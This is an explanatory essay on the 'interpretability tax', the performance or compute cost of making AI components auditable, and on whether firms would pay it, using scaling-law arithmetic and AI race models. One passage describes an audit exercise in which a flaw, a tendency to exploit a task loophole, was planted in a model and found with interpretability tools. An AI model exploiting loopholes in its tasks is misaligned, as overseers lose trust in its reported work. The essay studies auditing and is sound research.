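# The interpretability tax: what auditable model components cost and whether developers would pay

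## What the interpretability tax is, why it arises and how it is measured

The interpretability tax is the performance lost, or the extra compute, money or time spent, to make an AI system's components auditable. A component is auditable if a person or a tool can state its function and test that statement against what the component does. Most current AI systems have few auditable components. Developers choose a network's layout and training data, but the training procedure determines the rest, and afterwards nobody can say what most of the components are for. A developer who wants auditable components has to design the system to have them, which usually lowers performance or takes more resources.

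The term is related to an older one in AI safety, the alignment tax (or safety tax). This is what developers give up to make an AI system aligned, meaning that it pursues what they intend, compared with using an unaligned alternative. Much of the tax is developer time, compute or lost performance rather than money. If there were no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned system, and if the tax took away all of the performance, alignment would be impossible in practice. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguishes paying the tax, which means getting companies or governments to bear it, from reducing it through research. The interpretability tax can be one part of the alignment tax, because looking inside a system is one way to find out whether it is aligned.

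The size of the interpretability tax is a separate question from how large a tax a developer would accept, though discussions often confuse the two. The size is an engineering matter. The acceptable tax is the largest one a given developer would bear rather than ship the opaque alternative, and it depends on competitors, regulators, customers and how much the developer fears an accident. Two firms facing the same 30% increase in training compute may well decide differently. An experiment can measure the size of the tax without showing whether any firm would accept it, whereas a firm's decision to accept a tax shows that its limit is at least that high.

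### Parameters, loss and compute

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so worse predictions give a higher loss. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3 nats. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters to reduce the loss, and researchers then usually report the loss on text that they held back from training. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, which grows with the number of parameters and the amount of text.

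A model is interpretable by design if its developers built or trained it under constraints that make its internals readable. Post hoc interpretability is the analysis of a model trained without such constraints. It doesn't change the model, so it doesn't reduce performance, but it takes analysts' time and compute, and the resulting explanation may be wrong. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from nearly twenty organisations, lists cases in which a convincing account of a network's internals turned out to be false. The review suggests that training purely for performance and interpreting afterwards may not be the best way to get a model that is readable and performs well. But it also reports that many attempts to train for readable activations (the intermediate values that a network computes on the way to its output)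 did not produce competitive models.

### Why readable parts cost something

The most general reason for the tax is that the best model in a set is at least as accurate as the best model in any subset of it. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) apply this to interpretability without defining the term. They assume only that someone can judge each candidate model to be interpretable or not, and treat a demand for interpretability as a requirement to choose from the interpretable ones. Write H for the set of candidates, H_I for the interpretable subset, and R* for the lowest error rate that any model in a set achieves. Then R*(H) ≤ R*(H_I), whatever "interpretable" means, because every model in H_I is also in H.

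This inequality compares the best models, but training only finds a model that looks best on a finite sample. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split a trained model's error in two. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set. Estimation error is how much higher the trained model's error is, mostly because of overfitting (fitting accidents of the sample). A smaller set has a higher approximation error but leaves less room for overfitting. Suppose the opaque set has an approximation error of 5% and an estimation error of 6%, and the interpretable set has 7% and 2%. The interpretable model then has the lower total error, 9% against 11%.

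With a data set of a few hundred patients, an interpretable model can offset its approximation error by reducing estimation error. Language models have much less room to do this because they train on so much text that overfitting hardly matters, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) notes of its own experiments on large-scale web data. They have little estimation error to reduce, so approximation error accounts for most of the tax.

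A more specific cause is superposition, the packing of more features into a network's activations than there are dimensions, so that they overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is inside a quotation". A layer with 4,000 neurons has room for only 4,000 perfectly separate directions but vastly more that are nearly separate, and if most features are absent most of the time, the overlaps rarely do harm. A network that used one neuron per feature would need a layer 25 times as wide to hold 100,000 features. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary dense network as approximating the computations of a much larger, untangled one. The paper presents superposition as a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues think it is unsettled whether the hypothesis is true or merely useful.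 If it is roughly right, making a network readable uses up space that the network would otherwise fill with more features.

Module boundaries add to the interpretability tax. A module is a part with a defined input, output and job, which an engineer can examine, replace or remove separately. Sharkey and colleagues describe the idea that generalisation arises from shared computation as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning. In shared computation, the machinery that a network develops for one task also serves others. Module boundaries limit this sharing. If a module for contracts and a module for medical notes both need to recognise dates, each has to learn to do so separately, from its own share of the data. Information is also lost at a boundary whenever the agreed output format has no place for it. The size of the tax presumably depends on how much the modules' jobs have in common, which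 a designer may not know beforehand.

The last cause is hardware. Many readable designs are sparse, meaning that most weights are zero and each part connects to only a few others. In principle, a chip could skip the multiplications by zero. But current AI chips get their speed from multiplying full blocks of numbers stored next to each other in memory. When the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip either multiplies the zeros anyway or spends time looking up where the other weights are. Gao and colleagues call their weight-sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy". Unlike the subset inequality, this part of the tax could shrink with better software or different chips.

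### Why the cost may be close to zero

Under the subset inequality, the best interpretable model may be exactly as good as the best model overall, or so close that nobody could tell the difference. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) states that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises only when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable model. The next question is how often that set contains one.

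Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued for years that on many problems an interpretable model can be as accurate as an opaque one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she made the practical case for using interpretable models in courts and hospitals instead of explaining opaque ones. Her argument relies on the fact that, for many data sets, many different models fit about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose loss is within some small margin of the best.

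*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) set out assumptions under which a large Rashomon set must contain simpler models, and Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give the reasoning in a form that is easy to follow:

1. Suppose that every complex model has a simple model close to it, within a distance δ, in the sense that the two compute nearly the same function. Shallow decision trees, for instance, can stand in for deeper ones.
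2. Choose as many models as possible from the Rashomon set such that any two are at least 2δ apart, and draw a ball of radius δ around each. The balls do not overlap.
3. Each ball contains at least one simple model, by the first step. So the number of simple models that perform well is at least the number of balls, and a larger Rashomon set has room for more balls.

They argue that noise makes the Rashomon set large. If the outcome is partly random given the data, the measured loss varies more from sample to sample and models overfit more easily. The analyst then has to use simpler classes of model, in which a larger fraction of the candidates do about equally well. As a quick check, Rudin and colleagues recommend running several unrelated algorithms on the data to see whether they score alike. On a standard credit data set, the algorithms do. Such agreement is associated with a large Rashomon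 set but does not prove that the set is large, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also says.

Using a readable model can even lead to better predictions. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recalls a project that began in 2007 to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' trouble tickets and electrical records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods predicted no better than logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The power engineers could read the weighted sum, their comments exposed problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions.

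This argument doesn't seem to carry over very far to large language models, and Rudin largely concedes this. The 2025 paper separates noisy problems from "non-noisy" ones, where the input settles the answer (a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair), and places vision and language among the latter, where enormous neural networks dominate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* is more hopeful about vision and cites interpretable image networks that matched the accuracy of unconstrained ones. The division by noise seems slightly wrong for language, since the next word of a text is partly random and opaque networks still dominate. The argument's first step is more likely the weak point, because nobody has a class of small, readable functions that closely approximates a modern language model, and without one the balls may contain nothing simple.

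The tax can also be low when a constraint happens to match the structure of the task. The best-studied example comes from physics and chemistry. If someone rotates a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An equivariant network has this symmetry built in, so it does not have to learn it from examples. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that equivariant networks predicted the interactions between atoms better than unconstrained ones. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) likewise reports a lower loss for an equivariant transformer (the network design behind nearly all language models) than for an ordinary one. However, an equivariant network can be as opaque as any other. These results show that constraints do not always hurt performance, but they leave open whether language actually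 has the structure that people find readable.

### The units of the tax

Loss is the most sensitive unit because averaging over millions of tokens makes small differences detectable. It is also the hardest to interpret, and few people can say what a difference of 0.05 nats is worth to a customer.

Benchmark points are closer to what a buyer notices. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, defined the price as a trade-off with predictive accuracy, and later work has kept the phrase. *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) measures it on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The experiment fine-tunes the same small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on either the raw sentences or only graphs extracted from them, and takes the drop in accuracy as the price. Keeping the model and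 optimiser fixed is the right approach, because a comparison with the best available system would mix the effect of readability with that system's other differences. However, the text model had one training run and the graph model had three. Some of the test sets also have only 1,000 to 1,200 examples, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a small tax can be impossible to distinguish from noise.

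Training compute is the natural unit for developers because they buy it, but percentages can make this part of the tax look larger than it is. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) finds that GOSDT, an algorithm that searches for sparse decision trees, takes up to a hundred times as long as the ordinary method. Rudin notes that such searches now finish in seconds or minutes, even on large data sets. A hundredfold increase in the cost of training a frontier model, however, could be prohibitive.

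Inference cost is the cost of running the model after training. Developers pay for training once but for inference with every query, so inference can cost more in total for a popular product. A readable model that matches an ordinary model's performance by training on more text costs no more to run, but one that needs twice the parameters costs roughly twice as much per token.

Labour is the work of defining the modules, labelling the concepts or checking the explanations. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of three small circuits. A circuit is a small set of connected model parts that is sufficient for a particular behaviour, and one of the three just closed a quotation mark correctly.

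The tax can also be measured as delay, or how much later a developer ships. When progress is fast, delay can replace the other units. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates, using what it calls a naive extrapolation, that better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as about 22,000 times more compute, which is a doubling every seven or eight months. At this pace, a readable model that needs twice the compute is seven or eight months behind.

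### From a loss gap to a compute multiplier

Loss and compute are convertible, because loss falls with compute in a regular way. Over the range that experiments cover, the loss of a well-trained language model is close to a power law, L = a·C^(−α), where C is training compute and a and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. The compute multiplier is how many times more compute the auditable model needs to match the opaque model's performance. If the auditable model's loss is higher by a fraction g at equal compute, it has to spend m times as much, where

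(1 + g)·a·(mC)^(−α) = a·C^(−α), so m = (1 + g)^(1/α).

For α, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the paper on Steerling-8B, a language model that predicts through named concepts, give 0.06 for an ordinary model trained for comparison. With that value a 1% higher loss means about 1.18 times the compute, and a 5% higher loss about 2.25 times. Small gaps in loss are expensive because the curve is so shallow. The result is also sensitive to α:

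| Loss gap at equal compute | α = 0.07 | α = 0.06 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.15× | 1.18× | 1.22× | 1.39× |
| 5% | 2.0× | 2.25× | 2.7× | 5.1× |
| 10% | 3.9× | 4.9× | 6.7× | 24× |

The conversion holds only within the fitted range of compute. Text is partly unpredictable, so no amount of compute can push the loss below a certain floor, and the curve flattens near it. Madsen and colleagues estimate the floor for their ordinary model at 1.857 nats. At a loss of 2.5, about 0.64 nats are left to gain, and a 1% gap in loss is 4% of that. At a loss of 2.0, only 0.14 nats are left, and a 1% gap is 14% of that. The same percentage gap takes more and more compute to close as models improve, an effect that the right-hand column of the table approximates. If the auditable design's own floor is above the opaque model's current loss, no compute multiplier can close the gap.

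Extrapolation errors can be much larger than the tax. When Madsen and colleagues extended a straight power law from small models to their largest one, the prediction was off by 0.47 nats, which is about a fifth of the predicted loss and about four times a 5% gap in loss.

Models with the same loss may still differ in usefulness. Madsen and colleagues cite work on diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. In that work, the ranking by loss differed from the ranking on downstream tasks. A careful measurement of the tax therefore includes both loss and downstream performance.

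### Fixed and scale-dependent taxes

Researchers measure the tax on small models, because large ones cost too much to train twice. Whether the result holds for large models depends on the exponents of the two curves. If the auditable and the opaque model have the same exponent and differ only in the constant a, the multiplier is the same at every scale, so a tax of 1.5 times on a small model is also 1.5 times at the frontier. If the exponents differ, the multiplier changes in proportion to C^(α/α′ − 1), where α′ belongs to the auditable model. For example, if α = 0.06 and α′ = 0.05, each thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the tax by about four, so a design with a small tax in the laboratory could become unaffordable at the frontier. If α′ is larger than α, the tax shrinks as compute grows and may eventually become a gain.

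The work on equivariance contains an example of each, though in both cases the constraint helped. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* found that the constrained model was better by a similar factor at every compute budget it tested. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the constraint improved the exponent, so the advantage grew with compute. Since two studies of the same kind of constraint disagree on whether its effect grows with compute, the answer for readability should not be assumed. Comparisons made only at small scale could also mislead. *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that LSTMs, which transformers displaced, can be more efficient than transformers at small scale, so such a comparison could have suggested that the transformer carried a tax.

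The gap between two methods can change with scale even when their scaling exponents are equal. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of the move from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla scaling rules, two recipes for dividing compute between model size and data. The gain from that move depends on scale, though the exponent stays the same. The safest evidence is a series of matched pairs over as wide a range of compute as researchers can manage, and even then, extrapolating to ten times more compute calls for some caution.

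### Coverage

A figure for the interpretability tax means little without a figure for coverage, the share of a model's computation that passes through its auditable components. A developer can make the tax as low as they like by making almost none of the model readable. For example, if a well-labelled module contributed a tenth of each prediction and an opaque network contributed the rest, the tax would be close to zero, but an auditor who checked the module thoroughly would know very little about the model.

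Coverage can also fall unintentionally. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of SoLU, an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete so that each tends to represent one thing. Many neurons became readable, but the others still held a mix of features at very low strength. A later step, which rescales the layer's output, amplified these features again, so superposition returned through a part of the network that SoLU did not constrain. Anyone who looked only at the strong neurons would have overestimated how much of the computation was readable.

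Researchers therefore test coverage by intervention. They disable everything except the readable part to see whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour, then disable only the readable part to see whether it is necessary. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour it is meant to explain. That figure is for one behaviour at a time, and coverage of a whole model could be far lower. They add that components outside a circuit may handle the edge cases, which auditors have most reason to examine.

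## The argument that a profit-seeking firm would pay

A firm that cares only about profit might still accept an interpretability tax, because an opaque system can cost it money. The argument for this has four premises:

1. When an opaque AI system fails, part of the loss falls on the firm that built or deployed it.
2. Auditable components make such failures rarer.
3. Auditable components also save money, because engineers find faults faster, or bring in money from customers who cannot use opaque systems.
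4. These gains together exceed the profit that the firm gives up.

If all four hold, the firm pays without any concern for the public and without a law that forces it to.

*Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* (2023), a post by an AI researcher who writes as Beren, disputes the common claim that firms will refuse any technique that constrains an AI system, or lose to rivals who do. Beren argues that constraints often make a system worth buying, and that some capabilities, such as planning billions of years ahead, are worth nothing to any firm today, so giving them up costs almost nothing. The claim that firms cannot afford even a small tax also assumes an efficient market, whereas Beren expected a few conservative technology giants with plenty of slack. Beren adds that governments can impose the tax on everyone.

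Defenders of modular systems also give reasons more closely related to interpretability. Engineers can verify each module separately, which may make the product more reliable and easier to sell, though whether this is enough to verify the whole system is a separate question. Defenders also expect misaligned systems to cause small, local failures before any large one. Such failures could provoke the kind of public hostility that held back nuclear power, so a firm that foresees this has a commercial reason to be careful.

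The best-known statement of this argument from inside the industry is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wrote that firms do not use AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on what an opaque system does. In mortgage assessment, the obstacle is that lenders are legally required to explain their decisions. He said Anthropic would therefore try to turn interpretability into "a unique advantage", and he advised competitors who disliked the idea to invest in interpretability too.

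Some go further and argue that a completely interpretable model would support a multi-billion-dollar industry even if it were ten times less efficient than an opaque model. For instance, a company looking for biological markers of dementia might gladly train its model ten times longer if it could then read off which markers the model had found.

### The condition for paying

Let T be the profit that the firm loses each year through the tax. Let p₀ be the yearly probability of a serious incident with the opaque system, p₁ the probability with the auditable one, and L the part of the resulting loss that the firm itself bears. S is the yearly saving on debugging and N the yearly profit from new markets. The firm pays if

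T < (p₀ − p₁)·L + S + N.

The right-hand side is the firm's acceptable tax in dollars a year.

In an example with invented numbers, a firm makes $10bn a year in profit, and an auditable design would cost it 3% of that, or $300m. The design would cut the yearly probability of a serious incident from 4% to 2%. An incident would cost the firm $5bn, so the lower risk is worth $100m a year. Debugging would become $50m cheaper, and regulated customers who could not buy the opaque product would bring in $200m. The gains total $350m, which is more than the $300m cost, so the firm would adopt the design.

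Without the new customers, the gains are only $150m, and the firm ships the opaque system. No improvement in safety would change that decision, because even a design that prevented every incident would be worth $200m (4% of $5bn), and the savings on debugging would bring the total to $250m.

Suppose an incident does $50bn of damage in total, of which the firm bears a tenth. The same fall in probability is then worth $1bn a year to society, more than three times what the design costs the firm. The firm has no financial reason to count the harm that falls on outsiders, which economists call an externality.

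| Invented case | Fewer incidents | Savings | New profit | Acceptable tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm bears $5bn, new customers | $100m | $50m | $200m | $350m |
| Firm bears $5bn, no new customers | $100m | $50m | $0 | $150m |
| Firm bears all $50bn, no new customers | $1,000m | $50m | $0 | $1,050m |

A full calculation of the social costs and benefits would also include what customers lose if the product is weaker, and would exclude new profit that the firm takes from rivals. But the externality in the example is so large that these corrections would probably not reverse the result.

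### How much of the loss the firm bears

Limited liability caps L. Shareholders can lose only what they put into a company, so a start-up worth $2bn loses $2bn whether it causes $5bn of damage or $500bn. A profit-seeking start-up therefore treats the worst disasters as no worse than an ordinary bankruptcy. The cap is much higher for a firm that earns $10bn a year, and other gaps in liability probably matter more. Many victims could not show which system harmed them, and the law may give others no claim.

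Short horizons further reduce the weight of L. A yearly probability of 4% means one incident in 25 years on average. Over three years, the firm with the opaque system has an 88% chance of avoiding any incident, compared with 94% for the firm with the auditable one. An executive whose bonus depends on those three years would most likely see the tax and never see the incident it prevented. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats discounting of the future as a separate part of the racing problem, alongside the externality and the contest between firms.

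L may also be larger than the damages a court would award, because customers may leave after an incident and new regulation may lower profits for years. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) formally models the loss of customers. Two teams share a market in proportion to their speed of development. A team that ignores safety precautions is faster and has lower costs, but with some probability customers find out and stop using its product.

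Suppose the careless team is twice as fast and so gets two thirds of the market. If the careful team takes over the whole market whenever the careless team is found out, the two do equally well when the probability of discovery is 25%, before counting the cost of precautions. If the lost customers give up on AI instead, the probability has to be 50% for the two to do equally well.

Regulation after an incident affects every firm in the industry, so a firm that pays for auditable components still suffers from the incidents of rivals that did not. This weakens its incentive to pay. Auditability could even increase the firm's own legal exposure, because lawyers for the people harmed by a failure could trace it to a particular module, just as engineers can.

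### Whether audits prevent incidents

Nobody has a good estimate of p₀ − p₁, the fall in the probability of an incident. Amodei acknowledges a gap between abstract theory and practical value. He describes an exercise at Anthropic in which one team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This is decent evidence that the tools can help people who already know that something is wrong, but a finance director couldn't use it to estimate how many incidents a year the tools would prevent.

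A firm that doubts the benefit will discount it. If the auditable design has only a 50% chance of reducing incidents, the $100m in the example becomes $50m. The gains are then exactly $300m, and the firm has no reason to prefer either design. Low coverage also lowers the expected benefit, because audits do little about failures that begin in the parts nobody can read.

The firm may also use the safer system in more dangerous settings. The customers who bring in the $200m, such as lenders or hospitals, make high-stakes decisions, and a failure there could cost more than one in the old markets. A careful calculation would therefore raise L along with N.

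Cheaper safeguards are perhaps the most serious difficulty, because the firm will compare the auditable design with its next-best option as well as with doing nothing. Suppose that output filters, which block harmful answers before users see them, cost $20m a year and cut the probability of an incident from 4% to 2.5%. That reduction is worth $75m, so the filters have a net gain of $55m, compared with $50m for the auditable design, and the firm buys the filters. If adding the design would then lower the probability only from 2.5% to 2%, it would avoid another $25m in losses. Together with the savings and the new profit, its benefits would total $275m, which is still less than the tax.

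Post hoc interpretability is such a substitute, and it is mostly what Amodei has in mind. He compares it to an MRI scan. It examines a finished model, so the firm gives up no performance. His plan to sell explanations is evidence that he expects customers to pay for them, but not that Anthropic would sell a weaker model to provide better ones.

How well interpreting a trained model can substitute for designing a readable one depends on how many of the model's concepts can be found. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them. He was still willing to "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect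 most model problems by 2027. The better these methods become, the less a firm gains by paying for a design that is readable from the start.

### Savings and new customers

Beren's main example of a constraint that creates value is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model towards answers that people rate highly. RLHF narrows the range of text the model produces, and far more of that text is useful. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post, goes further and argues that every leading developer adopted RLHF, including some that seem to care little about alignment, because the models sold better. The post calls this a negative tax, meaning that a safety technique makes the system more capable.

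Two objections in the comments on that post seem right. The first is that RLHF trains models both to be helpful and to avoid harm. Training raters to reward only helpfulness, and to ignore harm, would probably not make the model less capable, so the safety part may still be a tax. The second is that a safety technique that improves the product is still a tax if spending the same money on something else would improve the product more.

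RLHF is also a rather poor analogy for auditability. It improves how well a model answers questions, which customers notice at once, but leaves the internals as opaque as before. Few customers will look at a module or a circuit. The direct beneficiaries of auditability are the firm's engineers, outside auditors and regulators, so the extra revenue has to come from markets where one of these groups can block a sale.

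The point about unwanted capabilities is even weaker. Commenters on *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* replied that longer planning horizons are profitable from minutes up to years, even if planning over billions of years is not. Each extension might be profitable when the firm makes it, so a profit-seeking firm would not stop at a safe point.

The claim that developers could afford a tenfold loss of efficiency is plausible for narrow products. A neural network for medical images often has between 10 and 150 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading language model. If training it costs $20,000, a tenfold increase adds $180,000, which a hospital supplier could recover from a single contract. The claim is much less plausible for a general model whose training already uses a large part of the developer's compute.

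Law can create or eliminate the new market. In 1987 the American College of Radiology offered voluntary accreditation for mammogram quality. Only half of providers applied and half of those passed, and in 1992 Congress made accreditation compulsory. After seven people died from poisoned Tylenol capsules in 1982, American regulators required tamper-evident packaging within two months. They could do this because manufacturers already knew how to make it. If lawmakers required AI products to be auditable, a firm with a working auditable product would gain customers from rivals without one.

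A firm can't count on the law to keep opaque products off the market, though. In 2025, Amodei argued against mandatory interpretability tests because it was not yet clear what a law should require companies to do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test their models. Such a rule would help customers tell careful firms from careless ones, but opaque products could still be sold.

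### What rivals change

So far T has been a fixed number, but in a competitive market the profit lost also depends on how rivals use their advantage. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that companies in a highly competitive market can't bear significant taxes unless someone enforces universal standards. He adds that even a firm without competitors has some incentive to avoid high-tax techniques.

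*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard formal model, in which several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0. A firm that would earn nothing from a rival's success has an enmity of 1.

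When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's lead, Δ, limits how much safety it can choose without being overtaken. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to set its own safety below s − Δ, so it can expect to gain at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. It stays behind as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead.

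Competition can make disaster likely in this model. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the probability of disaster is 67% when capabilities are public. With five teams it is 83%, because the top two are usually closer in capability. Halving the enmity to 0.5 lowers the two-team probability to 42%. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, the two-team probability is 50% at an enmity of 1 and zero at 0.5.

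Two assumptions make the model harsher than most AI markets. The first is that the winner takes everything, so a firm loses all its business if the tax is even slightly larger than its lead. The second, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, is that a disaster hits all firms equally. An ordinary product failure mostly hurts the firm responsible and may send its customers to rivals, which gives firms a reason for caution that the model leaves out.

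Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a softer contest, in which falling slightly behind only slightly reduces a firm's chance of winning. Each firm buys compute and divides it between performance and safety, and its probability of winning is its share of total performance. If profit is proportional to that probability, the firm in the invented example, which can bear a 3.5% loss of profit, could accept about 7% less performance against one equal rival and about 5% less against three. The whole argument therefore depends on whether AI markets resemble this contest or a winner-takes-all race.

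Jensen and colleagues' model also describes how the safety tax changes as compute gets cheaper. A firm uses X_s compute for safety and X_p for performance. Its performance is p = B·X_p^β, and its safety, the odds that it does not cause a disaster, is s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ). A and B measure how productive the firm is, α and β measure how well safety and performance scale with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. They treat θ as the size of the safety tax. It can be low or even negative if customers refuse unsafe products, as they might with self-driving cars.

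If a firm doubles both kinds of spending, s is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, that factor is 0.84, so odds of nine to one on a safe outcome fall to about 7.6 to one. Among identical firms, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper compute makes disaster more likely exactly when θ > α/β. They checked this and their other claims by computing equilibria for many sets of numbers, but did not prove them mathematically. Compute is getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, regularly updated statistics from a research organisation, reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023.

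Jensen and colleagues agree with Armstrong and colleagues that a large lead lets a firm spend on safety without worrying about performance. If one firm gets compute so cheaply that the others cannot compete, the probability of disaster approaches zero. But a smaller compute subsidy to a firm that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes disaster more likely.

Models of AI races differ on whether knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, it usually does, because a leader who sees a close competitor cuts safety. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a safe pace. Jensen and colleagues cite another model in which revealing capabilities lowers the risk unless the race is extremely competitive.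 The difference matters for auditable components because an outside audit that reassures one firm about a rival's safety may also reveal how far ahead the rival is.

The risk of a very large loss does not necessarily make firms careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds conditions under which players race regardless of how large the catastrophe is. The intuition is that a firm gains little by holding back if it expects a rival to cause the same disaster anyway. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that permanent racing is sustained when risk is low but is impossible when risk is high. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

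*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides some evidence that human participants in such a race develop less safely when they fall behind. If developers behave the same way, the highest tax that a firm in second or third place would accept could be lower than its expected profit suggests.

All these models use a single safety cost or a fixed formula for it. In *Safety tax functions*, the philosopher and mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt lets the cost vary freely with capability. He plots how much safety investment a technology needs at each level of capability, as a share of investment in capability. Some problems are "once-and-done", like fire-resistant building materials, and the required share falls after someone finds the solution. Others, like computer security, need continual spending. For many technologies, the required share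 probably peaks and then settles at a lower long-run level.

An interpretability tax could be a one-off cost, such as inventing a readable architecture, or a recurring one, if the architecture needs twice the compute for every model. A firm willing to pay the long-run level of the tax may still refuse to pay it at its peak, which could come just when the systems are most dangerous. Cotton-Barratt also replaces the single curve with contours for different levels of risk. When nobody knows how hard the problem is, the contours lie far apart, and a firm can't tell how much safety its spending has bought.

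### The tax as a delay

A compute multiplier can be expressed as a delay, which makes it possible to compare the tax with a firm's lead. If the compute available for a training run grows by a factor of g each year, it has grown by g^t after t years. A developer whose auditable model needs k times the compute must wait until g^t = k, so

delay in years = ln k / ln g.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. At fivefold growth, a model that needs twice the compute arrives about five months late, and one that needs a hundred times as much arrives about 34 months late.

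| Multiplier k | Delay at g = 2.5 | g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.4 months | 1.6 months | 1.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 2 | 9 months | 6 months | 5 months | 4.6 months |
| 10 | 30 months | 20 months | 17 months | 15 months |
| 100 | 60 months | 40 months | 34 months | 31 months |

The table includes a column for 2.5 because growth may slow. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by about that factor a year. Leading developers have outpaced it partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips and partly by training for longer. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI expects their growth to follow chip production more closely once they hold most of the supply. Epoch AI also attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, which it expects to reach a practical limit of about nine months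 around 2027.

Better algorithms would shorten the delay, but the formula counts only physical compute. If an auditable model also benefited fully from better algorithms, at the pace that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated, its effective compute would grow about fifteenfold a year, and a multiplier of two would set it back only about three months. The model might not benefit fully, because researchers develop most improvements for ordinary transformers.

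A developer can also avoid the delay by buying the extra compute now, if it has the money and can get the chips. The tax is then a dollar cost again, and it grows with the cost of training, which Epoch AI finds rises 3.5-fold a year.

How much delay a firm can accept depends on how far ahead of its competitors it is. A paid product has to beat open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. At g = 5, a four-month lead offsets a multiplier of about 1.7.

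The four-month figure is uncertain. It comes with an average gap of 8 points on Epoch's index of capabilities, which is nearly seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the British AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A lead of seven months would cover a multiplier of about 2.6, and a lead of eight months would cover about 2.9.

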